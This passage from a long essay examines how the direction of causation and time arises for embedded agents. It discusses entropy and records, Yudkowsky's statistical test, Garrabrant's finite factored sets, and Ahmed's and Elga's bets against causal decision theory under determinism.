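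The ready state itself need not have low entropy. Wolpert and Kipper imagine a cave where fallen stones spell out "Help!". The ready state here is a random scatter of stones, and it serves as one because an observer can rely on the stones having once been scattered that way. They use the same point to criticize Albert and Loewer, who argue that histories branch more towards the future than towards the past because entropy increases. The Earth's entropy has stayed roughly constant for a very long time, since it takes in sunlight and radiates heat, yet people know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks ahead. The relevant increase in entropy occurs when something resets the memory, whatever happens to the entropy of the thing remembered.

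Their case that human memory works like footprints is weaker. They argue that memory provides detailed information, as photographs do, and that it covers only the past. But the second reason is the fact they want to explain, and they acknowledge that little is yet known about how the brain stores information.

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, reach the same conclusion even for a completely reversible memory. They assume that a memory should not need fine-tuning to match the system it records. A reversible memory run backwards would work only if its state matched that system exactly, and a slight disturbance would spoil the match. According to Ball, in *Why We Can't Remember the Future*, the physicist Lorenzo Maccone was not persuaded, because Mlodinow and Brun let the memory track the system in only one direction, which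 seemed to him to assume an arrow of time without saying so. Wolpert and Kipper's definitions avoid this problem because they use only correlations between states at different times and do not specify which time came first.

### A world in equilibrium

If the box world runs for long enough, its ordered start no longer matters. An agent that sees seven particles on the left at step 101 should give a 70 per cent probability to six at step 102 and 30 per cent to eight, and almost exactly the same probabilities for step 100. The box no longer shows which way time runs. On the statistical account, causal direction disappears from everything the agent could observe at the coarse level. On Price's account, it disappears because nothing remains that can deliberate. Milburn and Shrapnel point out that an actuator in equilibrium with its surroundings cannot control them, and that there is nothing to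 learn in a world of pure noise.

Equilibrium does allow rare fluctuations, however, and a large enough one could produce a brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. An agent observing the box in equilibrium faces a small version of the same problem. If it saw seven particles on the left and inferred that there had been eight a step earlier, it would be wrong 70 per cent of the time. There is a 49 per cent chance that the number was six one step before and will be six one step after, so the order the agent sees is quite likely to be a brief peak.

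The evidence for a low-entropy past consists of records, but the usual reason for trusting records is that the past had low entropy, so records alone cannot settle whether it did. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments on both sides easily become circular in this way. This circularity weakens the statistical account as an answer to a sceptic. It matters less for explaining why agents see causes as they do, because that explanation can take the low-entropy past as given.

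### Two agents facing opposite ways

Suppose there are two boxes, each with its own row of digits. In the first, all ten particles are on the left at step 0. In the second, they are all on the left at step 100. The two conditions are consistent, because each way of filling the two rows gives exactly one history that meets both. An agent that relies on the order in the first box would regard the digit at step 50 in that box as a cause of what happens afterwards. An agent that relies on the order in the second would regard the digit at step 50 in its box as a cause of what happened at step 49 and earlier.

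Evans and colleagues accept that agents in pockets of the universe with opposed entropy gradients would disagree about the direction of causes and of time, and consider this a feature of the theory. On the statistical account, the agents do not really conflict, because each correctly describes what depends on what, given the ordered end nearest to it. Neither account provides a further fact that would make one agent right and the other wrong.

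The agreement lasts only while the pockets are isolated. Suppose the first agent sends a signal at step 10 that reaches the second at step 20. The second agent's records of step 20 exist at earlier steps, so at step 12 it can send a reply that reaches the first agent at step 5. The first agent could then know at step 10 whether it will send the signal, and might do the opposite. This creates a time loop like the one with the reversing cell in Life, even though this world's rule contains no loops. A history with both ordered ends exists only if the agents happen not to produce such a contradiction.

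The two accounts would disagree more clearly about an agent whose own direction was opposite to that of its surroundings. On Price's account the direction of causation would follow the agent, while on the statistical account it would follow the surroundings. The physics of the minimal machine seems to rule out such an agent, because it would have to run on a local gradient pointing the wrong way. The low-entropy beginning is therefore the better explanation of the direction, and Price's account explains why agents describe this particular asymmetry in terms of causes.

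### Does deliberation presuppose a direction of time?

An agent deliberates by gathering information, weighing its options and then acting. If "then" means "later", Price seems to assume a direction of time in order to explain the direction of causation. He answers that a deliberating agent has a personal time in which its options lie in the future, and that perhaps this is what "future" should mean here. Milburn and Shrapnel agree, and identify personal time with the order in which the agent's records accumulate.

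The order in which records accumulate can be defined without assuming a direction. Suppose one slice of an agent's history contains records a and b, another contains a, b and c, and a third contains only a. Each set of records fits inside the next larger one, so the slices can be ordered without knowing which came first. The agent's future is then the end with more records. This stops working when the memory fills up, because a finite agent has to erase old records to make room for new ones. The heat from erasure still marks a direction, but then the reply relies on the same entropy gradient as the statistical account.

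Even with that help, the minimal machine does not really deliberate. It can choose its actions at random while it learns, and Milburn and Shrapnel, prompted by Price, concede that it is too simple to explain how an agent controls what it does. They quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that one's present action is in a sense the "only ultimate contingency". In *The Practical Arrow*, Price (2024) discusses Ismael's related suggestion that agents are part of the universe and that their gathering of knowledge is connected to the world it represents. An embedded agent therefore has a reason, one that does not appeal to entropy, to treat its own choice as open. But this reason alone does not settle whether the events that depend on the choice come before or after it.

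## Can causal order be read off from patterns of dependence?

An agent that cannot get a causal direction from the laws of its world might still infer one from statistics. Two effects of the same cause tend to be correlated, while two independent causes of the same effect do not. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test that uses this difference to find the direction of causation without knowing the order of events in time.

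Suppose someone has recorded two variables at many moments and laid the snapshots out in a row, but no longer knows which end of the row came first. Call three neighbouring snapshots L, M and R, for left, middle and right, and call the variables in them L1, L2 and so on. The test assumes that each snapshot generates the next one partly by chance, and that it generates the two new values separately. If causes run from left to right, M1 tells someone who knows L1 and L2 nothing new about M2, because L1 and L2 are its only causes:

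P(M2 | L1, L2, M1) = P(M2 | L1, L2)

For someone who knows R1 and R2 instead, M1 generally does make a difference, because M1 and M2 jointly produce the values in R, and knowing an effect links one's beliefs about its causes:

P(M2 | R1, R2, M1) ≠ P(M2 | R1, R2)

If causes run from right to left, the equals sign and the inequality sign change places.

Yudkowsky gives the example of two siblings, Alpha and Betty, who throw rocks through a window when their parents are out. To add numbers, suppose each of them then throws with probability one half, independently of the other, and nobody else ever breaks the window. Someone who knows only that the parents are out gives Betty a one-half chance of having thrown a rock, and learning what Alpha did does not change this. Someone who knows only that the window is broken gives her a two-thirds chance, and learning that Alpha is innocent makes it certain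 that she threw one.

The test also gives the expected answer for Life, which is deterministic. Each slice fixes the next, so someone who knows the slice before M learns nothing more from a single cell of M. But someone who knows only the slice after M can learn something from one. If that later slice is empty, a cell that was alive in M cannot have had exactly two or three live neighbours, because otherwise it would have survived.

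In a reversible automaton, the next slice determines M just as the previous one does, so one cell of M adds no information in either direction and the test can't identify a causal direction. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but suggested that similarities between distant regions might still reveal one. In his example, people would be astonished if a probe crossed the universe and found another planet of English-speaking humans, because no signal could have reached both planets from a common source in the past. But he admitted that calling the similarity surprising reintroduces probability.

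### Two windows

A reader soon found a case where the test gives the wrong answer. On Monday someone decides to buy two windows of equal mass, as large as the money in two bank accounts allows. The account balances are L1 and L2, and the masses of the windows are M1 and M2. On Tuesday vandals break both windows, and glass of mass R1 falls inside the house while the rest, of mass R2, falls outside.

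The bank balances do not determine the mass of a window, because they also depend on the price of glass. Someone who knows the balances can therefore still learn M2 exactly from M1. But someone who finds 7 kilograms of glass inside and 13 outside already knows that each window weighed 10 kilograms, so learning M1 adds nothing about M2. The test therefore implies that the broken glass caused the windows and the windows caused the bank balances.

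Another reader called this cheating, like a proof that divides by zero, because M1 always equals M2. The critic asked whether it would still be cheating if one window were always twice as heavy as the other, and the example works just as well that way. A better reply is that the example violates the test's assumption that M1 and M2 are generated separately, since the unrecorded price of glass affects both. But adding the price to L doesn't rescue the test. The balances and the price together determine both masses, so M1 adds no information in either direction, and the test gives no answer instead of a wrong one. The test works only if the list of causes is complete and the effects don't fully determine those causes. Reversible automata fail the second condition, because each slice fully determines the one before it.

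### Why a chain fits its own reverse

The test also needs at least two variables in each snapshot. With only one, the record is a chain in which a causes b and b causes c, and no amount of data about a, b and c can distinguish this chain from its reverse. In a causal graph, the probability of a complete outcome is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the chain, that product can be rewritten step by step:

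P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b)

= P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b)

= P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b)

The middle line is the formula for a graph in which b causes both a and c, and the last line is the formula for a chain in which c causes b and b causes a. All three graphs allow exactly the same probability distributions, which makes them observationally equivalent. For example, let a be a fair coin, let b copy a 90 per cent of the time, and let c copy b 80 per cent of the time. The statistics would be the same if c were tossed first, b copied c 80 per cent of the time, and a copied b 90 per cent of the time.

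A graph in which a and c both cause b is different because it makes a and c independent until someone learns b. Alpha, Betty and the window have this structure, and so do M1, M2 and either variable in R. Yudkowsky tests for this pattern. An intervention would also distinguish the two chains, since setting b by hand changes c in one and a in the other. But an agent in a grid still has to establish what counts as an intervention.

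### Why "save time"?

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who co-wrote the survey that introduced Emmy, came to the same problem from decision theory. MIRI's *Saving Time* describes his aim as saving the concept of time from the causal loops that decision problems create. In Newcomb's problem, an agent is tempted to think of its decision as coming before the predictor fills the boxes, but someone simulating every atom would see the boxes filled first. Garrabrant thinks there may be several systems of "before" and "after", but he doubts that this removes every loop. For example, if two programs in a prisoner's dilemma can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, then each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

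Garrabrant hopes to untangle these loops through abstraction. In Newcomb's problem, a coarse version of the act, such as a summary of what the agent will do, would come before the boxes are filled, and the detailed physical act would come after. Causal graphs handle this order badly. A coarse variable is a function of a detailed one, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, so the arrow would naturally run the other way, from the detailed variable to the coarse one.

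He also criticizes the usual methods for inferring causes from data. They start from a given list of variables, and he argues that their conclusions depend heavily on that list. Someone who records two bits X and Y could equally have recorded X and whether the bits match. Yudkowsky's test also depends on the list of variables, as the example of the two windows showed.

### Factoring a set of possibilities

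Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts instead from a bare set of possibilities and treats every question about them as a variable. A question divides the set into groups, one for each answer. A factorization is a collection of questions, called factors, each with more than one answer, such that every combination of their answers picks out exactly one possibility.

Take the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. "Is it at least 2?" and "Is it odd?" form a factorization, because "yes, no" gives 2, "yes, yes" gives 3, and so on. Replacing either question with "Is it 1 or 2?" gives another. With the single question "Which number is it?", that makes four factorizations of a set of four. A set of eight already has 1,681. Three further definitions then do all the work:

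- **History:** the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the value of the variable.
- **Orthogonality:** two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- **Time:** X is before Y if every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains something more.

A variable's history is a set of factors, not a world history. Garrabrant compares it to the region of the past from which light could have reached an event. If one event can influence a second, anything that could have influenced the first could also have influenced the second.

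His main example is the Game of Life. The possibilities are all world histories that start from a finite board, and the factors are the questions "Was this cell alive at step 0?", one for each cell. The history of a cell at step 1 is the three-by-three patch around it at step 0, and the history of a cell at step 2 is the five-by-five patch. A cell at step 1 is therefore strictly before the same cell at step 2. Two cells whose patches do not overlap are orthogonal. This order follows without anyone drawing causal arrows, but taking the factors from step 0 already made step 0 the beginning.

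This approach orders coarse and detailed variables correctly. Whatever fixes a detailed variable also fixes any function of it, so the coarse version can never come strictly after the detailed one. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem has a settled disposition to take one box or two, its hand occasionally slips, and the disposition and the slip are independent factors. The predictor reads only the disposition. The history of the opaque box's contents is then the disposition alone, while the history of the act includes both factors, so the disposition and the contents both come strictly before the act. But if the agent's hand never slips, all three have the same history and none is strictly before the others. This removes the loop but leaves no order between the act and the contents. *Finite Factored Sets* lists unravelling causal loops as future work.

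### From independence to order

Orthogonality is defined in terms of the factors, without probabilities. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects it to probabilistic independence. Two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent of one another, and the same holds given a third variable.

The version with a third variable needs a more careful definition of history, because learning something can make independent factors dependent. Suppose the factors are two independent coin flips. The first flip's history contains only itself, but given that the flips match, its history contains both, because anything that affects the second flip is now evidence about the first.

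The phrase "every assignment" matters in the theorem because an independence that holds only at one exact setting does not come from the factors. For example, if both coins are fair, the first coin is independent of whether the two match, even though both coins determine whether they match. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, this independence disappears. (The later paper by Garrabrant, Wache and others biases the first coin instead, which would not have this effect if the second stayed fair.)

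The theorem makes it possible to argue from observed independences to an order. Let X and Y be two bits with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% |

X and Y are strongly dependent, since Y is 1 in 90 per cent of cases where X is 0 and in 10 per cent of cases where X is 1. With only these two variables, the standard methods cannot determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. Let Z be X XOR Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ. Z is 1 in 9 out of 10 cases where X is 0 and in 81 out of 90 cases where X is 1. Both proportions are 90 per cent, so X and Z are independent.

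Suppose this independence comes from the factors, whatever they are, so that X and Z are orthogonal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Y and Z together fix X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z.
2. X and Z share no factors, so the whole history of X lies inside the history of Y.
3. By the same reasoning with X and Z exchanged, the whole history of Z lies inside the history of Y.
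4. Z is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, and X does not share it.

X is therefore strictly before Y in every factored set that fits, including those with hidden factors. The simplest explanation of the table is that X and Z are the outputs of two independent processes, each producing a 1 with probability 90 per cent, and Y is computed from X and Z.

### Is "before" the same as "causes"?

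One sceptical reader of an introduction to the theory wrote a short program that first sets Y to 1 with probability 18 per cent. It then chooses X by a fair coin flip if Y is 1, and sets X to 1 with probability 81/82 if Y is 0. The program reproduces the table exactly, and Y clearly causes X in the program.

The reply was that the program's numbers are finely tuned. If 81/82 becomes 95 per cent, for example, the chance that Z is 1 falls to about 69 per cent when X is 0 and stays at about 90 per cent when X is 1, so X and Z are no longer independent. When X and Z are separate sources, changing either one's probability leaves them independent. This is a good reason to prefer the story in which X comes first, but it isn't a proof, because the tuning could be a coincidence. Another reader pointed out that exact independence has probability zero if one picks a distribution at random, so the argument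 has to assume that independences usually have structural explanations.

Some coincidental independences are common. Let X be "this person is taller than the median" and Y "this person is older than the median". Each is true of half the population, so X is independent of X XOR Y, however height and age are related. Y is independent of X XOR Y for the same reason, so the method implies that X and Y each come strictly before the other. cousin_it, a commenter on *Finite Factored Sets*, raised this example, and Garrabrant answered that the method isn't meant for probabilities of exactly one half. He suggested adding symmetries to the theory to handle them.

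cousin_it's other objection goes to the meaning of "before". Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside ten, including her three. Her knowledge has fewer factors in its history than his, so it comes before his. The result is the same if Bob looks first and then tells Alice what was in three of them, although her knowledge is now an effect of his. If Alice also looks in an envelope that Bob never sees, her knowledge is no longer before his, but it becomes so again when she forgets that envelope. Garrabrant conceded that he had no great answer. He maintained that the information Alice has comes before the information Bob has, even where the physical events come in the other order.

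The order therefore seems better read as "depends on fewer basic facts" than as "causes". It is still useful to a decision theorist, who needs to know what could stay the same if an act were different. The theory can also help identify which concepts are basic. If an object's colour and the bit written on it are independent, their XOR is a derived property, and we can use the theory to infer this from probabilities. The neighbourhood criterion for reversible automata gave the opposite answer under one recoding of the cells, and it offered no similar way to tell which encoding was basic.

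### Factored space models

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the ordinary language of probability and compares it with causal graphs. It calls orthogonality "structural independence" and the order "structural time". X comes before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X, so structural independence alone defines the order.

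Factored spaces can represent some patterns of dependence that causal graphs cannot. One example involves the energies of all the particles in a gas, its temperature, and the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. Once the temperature is known, the energies provide no further information about the reading. The temperature also adds nothing once the energies are known, because they determine it. But the energies and temperature together do provide information about the reading. No causal graph can represent all three facts, because under the standard rule for reading independences off a graph, the first two would make the reading independent of both the energies and the temperature. A factored space can represent all three, and the fundamental theorem applies to any functions of the variables, including totals and averages.

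Garrabrant and colleagues turn any acyclic causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. If bit a causes bit b, there are three factors: the value of a, the value b would take if a were 0, and the value b would take if a were 1. The history of a contains only the first factor, while the history of b contains all three, so a comes strictly before b. In general, one variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it comes strictly before the other in structural time.

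Observational equivalence remains under this construction. Starting with an arrow from b to a instead gives three different factors and puts b first, and any distribution over two bits can arise from either arrow. Only special patterns, such as the independence of X and X XOR Y, favour one direction.

### Which slice comes first in a reversible world?

In a reversible automaton, the last slice determines the whole world history just as the first does, so it can supply the factors equally well. cousin_it also raised this point, and Garrabrant agreed that a large computation has very many factorizations, each with its own "before". He sketched an answer using a world of two cells. The derivation that follows applies the definitions above to a slightly larger world.

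One example is a world made of a ring of four cells, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new state is the XOR of its own state and its two neighbours' states. On this ring the rule is its own inverse, because after two steps a cell's state is the XOR of its own original state taken three times and every other cell's taken twice. The world lasts for two slices, and a′, b′, c′ and d′ are the cells in the last one. There are 16 world histories, and either slice provides four factors with two values each.

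| | Factors from the first slice | Factors from the last slice |
|---|---|---|
| History of a | a | d′, a′, b′ |
| History of a′ | d, a, b | a′ |
| Order | a strictly before a′ | a′ strictly before a |

The rule allows both orders, but probabilities can distinguish them. Suppose each cell of the first slice is 1 with probability 10 per cent, independently of the others. Each cell of the last slice is then 1 with probability 24.4 per cent, but b′ is 1 with probability 63.1 per cent if a′ is 1, because both depend on a and b. The cells of the last slice are therefore not independent, so they cannot be the factors. The argument from the two-bit example also applies here. Cell a is independent of b and d taken together, and is determined by a′, b and d together, so the history of a′ contains the history of a. By the same reasoning it also contains the history of b, so a is strictly before a′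 in every factored set that fits these independences.

If the cells of the first slice are independent fair coins, all 16 world histories are equally likely, and the cells of the last slice are also independent fair coins. The argument then works in both directions, so it would put a strictly before a′ and a′ strictly before a. No factored set can match all of these independences, and the distribution is symmetric between the two slices.

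The direction therefore came from the independent 10 per cent probabilities on the first slice. Putting them on the last slice instead would reverse the order without any change to the rule. In this respect the result agrees with Ismael, who traces causal direction to a low-entropy past. In the direction of structural time, the entropy of a single cell rises from 0.47 bits in the first slice to 0.80 in the last, while the entropy of the whole slice stays at 1.88 bits.

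An agent might have trouble using this. cousin_it noted that after a reversible world has run for a long time, almost everything in it looks independent of everything else. Garrabrant correctly replied that the false independences are only approximate, but the departures from exact independence become tiny. A cell that is the XOR of 20 cells from the first slice is 1 with probability 49.4 per cent, and distinguishing that from a fair coin takes tens of thousands of observations. An embedded agent also sees only one world history. It could treat different patches of a large grid as repeated trials, because the same rule applies everywhere, but it would have to assume that the patches started out independent and alike.

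### Interventions that nobody can compute

Experimenters usually get round these difficulties by acting. If someone sets b at random and c changes, b causes c. But an embedded agent's act is a product of the past, so some earlier cause might produce both the act and its apparent effects. *Limiting Causality by Complexity Class*, an essay by the LessWrong user Bunthut, proposes a weaker definition of intervention that such an agent's acts could meet.

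In the ordinary sense, X depends on Y if knowing Y improves one's predictions of X. Bunthut restates this as the condition that some program can predict X better when given Y as input. One can then restrict which programs count. X is "polynomially dependent" on Y if a program can do this in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. An act counts as an intervention if it doesn't depend on the past in this restricted sense. The agent can estimate the consequences of such acts from the frequencies it observes.

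Unlike ordinary dependence, the restricted kind can be one-sided. A good cryptographic scrambling function is quick to run, but nobody knows a quick way to learn anything useful about its input from its output. In this restricted sense, as far as anyone knows, the output depends on the input but not vice versa.

Under this proposal, an agent's act is an intervention only if no admissible program can predict the choice. Newcomb's problem is set up so that the agent lacks the computing power to choose that unpredictably. Whatever it chooses, a very simple computation still links the choice to the prediction. The agent also cannot make the ordinary effects of its acts independent of what it does. Bunthut suggests that this inability places an event in an agent's subjective future. The prediction would then be in the agent's subjective future, although the predictor made it yesterday.

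Commenters on *Limiting Causality by Complexity Class* were not persuaded. One thought the restriction was a special case of the existing idea of "normality conditions", which rank some interventions as more normal than others, and saw no particular advantage in ranking them by complexity. Bunthut answered that the proposal limits which dependencies count and does not limit interventions. The same commenter cited Pearl's advice to isolate a system and rely on outside knowledge that the experiment can be repeated. Bunthut replied that the person isolating the system is also part of the world, and that knowing the experiment is repeatable is already causal knowledge. This reply seems right for an agent that has to account for the whole world, including itself. But the commenter also asked for a concrete example with probabilities and functions, and Bunthut didn't give one.

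Another commenter asked how the size of the input is measured, since a complexity limit has to be defined relative to it. Bunthut answered that it is the precision with which Y is specified. In a grid, that would presumably be the number of cells whose states are given. This creates a problem for the proposal, because the number of rule applications needed to compute a cell from the slice k steps earlier grows only as a fixed power of k. No act in a cellular automaton is therefore polynomially independent of the recent past, but only, at most, of a past too remote for anyone to simulate the steps in between. The restriction also gives no direction in the XOR world, where an act is exactly as quick to compute from the two slices after it as from the two before.

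A tighter limit, based on what a particular predictor can compute, would avoid the first of these problems, but the order of events would then depend on who is predicting whom. Suppose two agents face identical boxes that were filled yesterday, and only one agent can carry out a computation too long for the predictor. By Bunthut's criterion, the contents of the boxes are in that agent's past but in the other agent's future.

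## What should an agent do if its choice settles what the past was?

In a deterministic world, an agent's act carries information about every earlier slice. The differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that makes them matter. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes a woman called Suzie, who must take one of two bets on a proposition P:

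| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that Suzie would now take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she thinks she is free to take either bet.

If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore values Bet 2 at $1 and Bet 1 at −$1. CDT starts from the fact that nothing Suzie does now has any effect on 10 million BC. If p is her probability for P, its values are:

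Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie knows she will lose.

Suzie's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The truth of P is worth $11 to her whichever bet she takes, like the million in Newcomb's problem, and Bet 1 is worth an extra $9 whether or not P is true, like the thousand. Ahmed thinks his case is stronger for two reasons. Many thoughtful people take both boxes, but everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. And only a very gullible person would believe in a perfect predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. The second reason seems better than the first, because people may have preferred Bet 2 largely to avoid the certain loss of $1 from Bet 1. Adding $10 to every payoff would remove that loss without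 changing the comparison between the bets, since Bet 2 would bring Suzie $11 and Bet 1 would bring her $9.

### The same bet in a reversible automaton

Suzie's belief about her world is true of any deterministic cellular automaton. Suppose an agent takes Bet 1 by making a certain cell live and Bet 2 by making it dead. The slices that could have existed 100 steps earlier divide into those that lead to a live cell now and those that lead to a dead one. P is the proposition that the actual slice was one that leads to a dead cell.

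The ring of four cells from the discussion of factored sets gives a simple case. Its state repeats every two steps, so the slice 100 steps ago was identical to the present one. If cell a records the bet, P is just the proposition that cell a was 0 a hundred steps ago. Four cells are too few to deliberate, but a larger pattern could face the same payoffs.

The bet also works in Life, because any earlier slice determines the act. If the rule is reversible, a second bet is possible, on the slice 100 steps later. Let Q be the claim that running the rule backwards from that later slice leads to Bet 2, and let Q replace P in the table of payoffs. CDT's usual method is to change the act and run the rule forwards. By this method, Q would be true if the agent took Bet 2 and false if it took Bet 1, so a CDT agent takes Bet 2 and wins $1.

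In a time-symmetric automaton such as the XOR world, these two bets are mirror images. A causal decision theorist who runs the rule forwards wins one and loses the other, while one who runs it backwards does the reverse. The laws give no reason to prefer either method. EDT takes Bet 2 in both cases.

### Keep the past or keep the laws

Schwarz (2014) describes the underlying problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. CDT tells agents to hold fixed whatever they cannot affect, which includes the past and the laws. But these together entail what the agents will do, so holding both fixed leaves no room for a different choice. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes the standard view that a different choice under deterministic laws would require either a broken law or a different distant past.

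Lewis supposes that a small miracle breaks a law just before the act. P concerns the distant past, so it has the same truth value whichever bet Suzie imagines taking. This supposition leads CDT to Bet 1. On the ring, the same supposition changes the state of cell a now but not its state 100 steps ago.

Cian Dorr rejects miracles of this kind. He keeps the laws fixed and lets the past differ. On his view, if cell a on the ring were 0 now, it would also have been 0 a hundred steps ago. Likewise, P would be true if Suzie took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1, so if she follows CDT with this supposition, she takes Bet 2.

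This method can fail in Life, where a changed slice may have no predecessor. In a reversible automaton the changed slice always has exactly one past, although it may be a strange one. Changing a single cell, leaving the rest of the slice alone and running the rule backwards will often destroy an ordered start. One could instead keep the ordered start and change a distant cell whose influence arrives just in time for the act, as with the digits that slid past the box of particles. The choice between these two methods doesn't matter for Suzie's bet, because P is true in every lawful history that contains Bet 2.

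### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second bet creates more problems for miracles. In the version in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws. The agent can raise its hand to affirm D or keep its hand down to deny D. Since its evidence favours D and it cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods, it should obviously affirm D.

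Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent is 90 per cent confident of D and thinks the probability that it will raise its hand is one half, whether or not D is true. EDT values affirming at 0.9 and denying at 0.1.

Under Lewis's supposition, if D is true and the agent is not going to raise its hand, then raising it would take a miracle, which would make D false. So affirming D would be correct only if D is true and the agent is going to raise its hand anyway, which has probability 0.45. Denying D would be correct if D is already false (0.1), assuming the supposition leaves it false. It would also be correct if D is true and the agent is going to raise its hand (0.45), because keeping the hand down would then take a miracle. Denying is worth 0.55 and affirming 0.45, so under CDT the agent should deny a theory it thinks is very probably true.

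| What CDT keeps fixed | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws |
|---|---|---|
| The past, breaking a law | Bet 1, a certain loss | Deny D |
| The laws, changing the past | Bet 2, a certain win | Affirm D |

### Elga's dilemma

Holding the laws fixed wins both bets, but it has a drawback for anyone who became a causal decision theorist because of Newcomb's problem. Elga describes a case he calls "Newcomb on the past". H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent will raise its hand. The agent greatly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep its hand down. It cannot affect 1900, and whatever happened then, keeping its hand down is a little better. The argument for taking both boxes therefore also supports keeping the hand down. But CDT with fixed laws recommends raising it when the agent is confident enough of D and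 wants H enough, because raising the hand would then make H very probable.

Elga proves that this conflict affects every theory that values an option by averaging over outcomes on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT all belong to this family. No such theory can both affirm D in the bet on the laws and keep the hand down in Newcomb on the past, however small the reward for doing so. A shortened version of the proof goes as follows:

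1. Let a be the probability of D on the supposition that the agent raises its hand. In that case D implies H, so H has a probability of at least a.
2. Keeping the hand down must be better even when the reward for it is tiny, so H must be at least as probable on that supposition. Call its probability there d, so that d is at least a.
3. If the hand stays down, H and D cannot both be true. D is therefore false with a probability of at least d, which means that denying D is worth at least d.
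4. Affirming D is worth a, which is no more than d. The theory therefore cannot prefer affirming D.

The proof doesn't depend on how a theory defines its suppositions, so a better account of miracles will not help. Following an argument by Toby Solomon, Elga also shows that no supposition can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged if D is more likely than not. For example, if D stays at 90 per cent, H must have a probability of at least 90 per cent on the supposition that the hand went up and at most 10 per cent on the supposition that it stayed down, so H's probability can't be the same in both cases.

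### What causal theorists can give up

James Joyce denies that the bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem. In his view, an argument that one option is better in every state applies only if the states are independent of the options, and here they are not. Ahmed considers a similar objection, that two of the four cells in his table describe impossible outcomes. Once those cells are removed, Bet 1 is a sure loss and Bet 2 a sure gain, so CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that CDT's formula gives the impossible cells positive weight. He is right about the formula, so the objection is better understood as a proposal to revise CDT.

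Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson propose a theory that, according to Elga, leaves out combinations of an act and a causal hypothesis that the laws rule out. It was designed for cases like the bet on the past and needs an addition to handle the bet on the laws. Their paper *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes this problem to the standard treatment of counterfactuals, under which the laws would be different if a determined agent did otherwise. The paper offers two repairs. One adds impossible worlds, in which the agent does what the laws forbid and the laws hold anyway. The other describes the decision with rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible world. Elga worries that approaches of this sort give up fairly basic assumptions about possibility and meaning, so something else has to replace those assumptions.

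Under Boris Kment's repair, as Elga roughly summarises it, an agent evaluates each option after assuming that the option is compatible with all truths beyond the agent's causal influence. Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so it is worth −$1, and Bet 2 is worth $1 by the same reasoning. Kment wants this result but also wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The rough formula makes that difficult for an agent that is certain of determinism. If such an agent assumes that an option is compatible with the whole past and the laws, it is in effect assuming that it will take the option, so the rule risks becoming EDT.

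An agent could also use different suppositions in different decisions, holding the laws fixed when it bets on the laws and the past fixed when it bets on the past. Elga thinks this is worth exploring but sees no obvious rule for decisions that involve both kinds of bet. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which the proof doesn't cover, gives both verdicts Elga wants but faces counterexamples of its own.

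Rejecting determinism doesn't remove the problem. Ahmed gives a version with chancy laws, in which a proposition Q about the distant past has a 20 per cent probability if the agent takes the first option and an 80 per cent probability if it takes the second:

| | Q is true | Q is false | Expected value given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | $3 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| Second option | $1 | −$3 | $0.20 |

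The first option is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it, although people who take it lose 20 cents on average.

Price's theory of causation offers another response. If a cause is anything an agent can use as a means, Suzie's choice causes P to be true, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that under determinism every act would then cause all of its own determining causes, so the theory no longer seems to him to be about causation. His objection is fair in Suzie's world, where the low-entropy past gives causation a direction. It is much weaker in a reversible automaton in equilibrium, where nothing marks the earlier slice as the cause.

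For an agent in a cellular automaton, keeping the laws fixed seems the better choice. A history that breaks the automaton's rule anywhere is not one of that world's histories, so an agent that plans around one is planning for something that cannot happen. Lewis, by contrast, could regard a small miracle as a minor departure from the actual world. Keeping the laws fixed does leave the problem in Elga's second case. Drawing on Dorr and Barry Loewer, Elga suggests that causal theorists could tolerate this problem because hardly anyone has preferences about the exact state of the world in 1900.

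### News from the future

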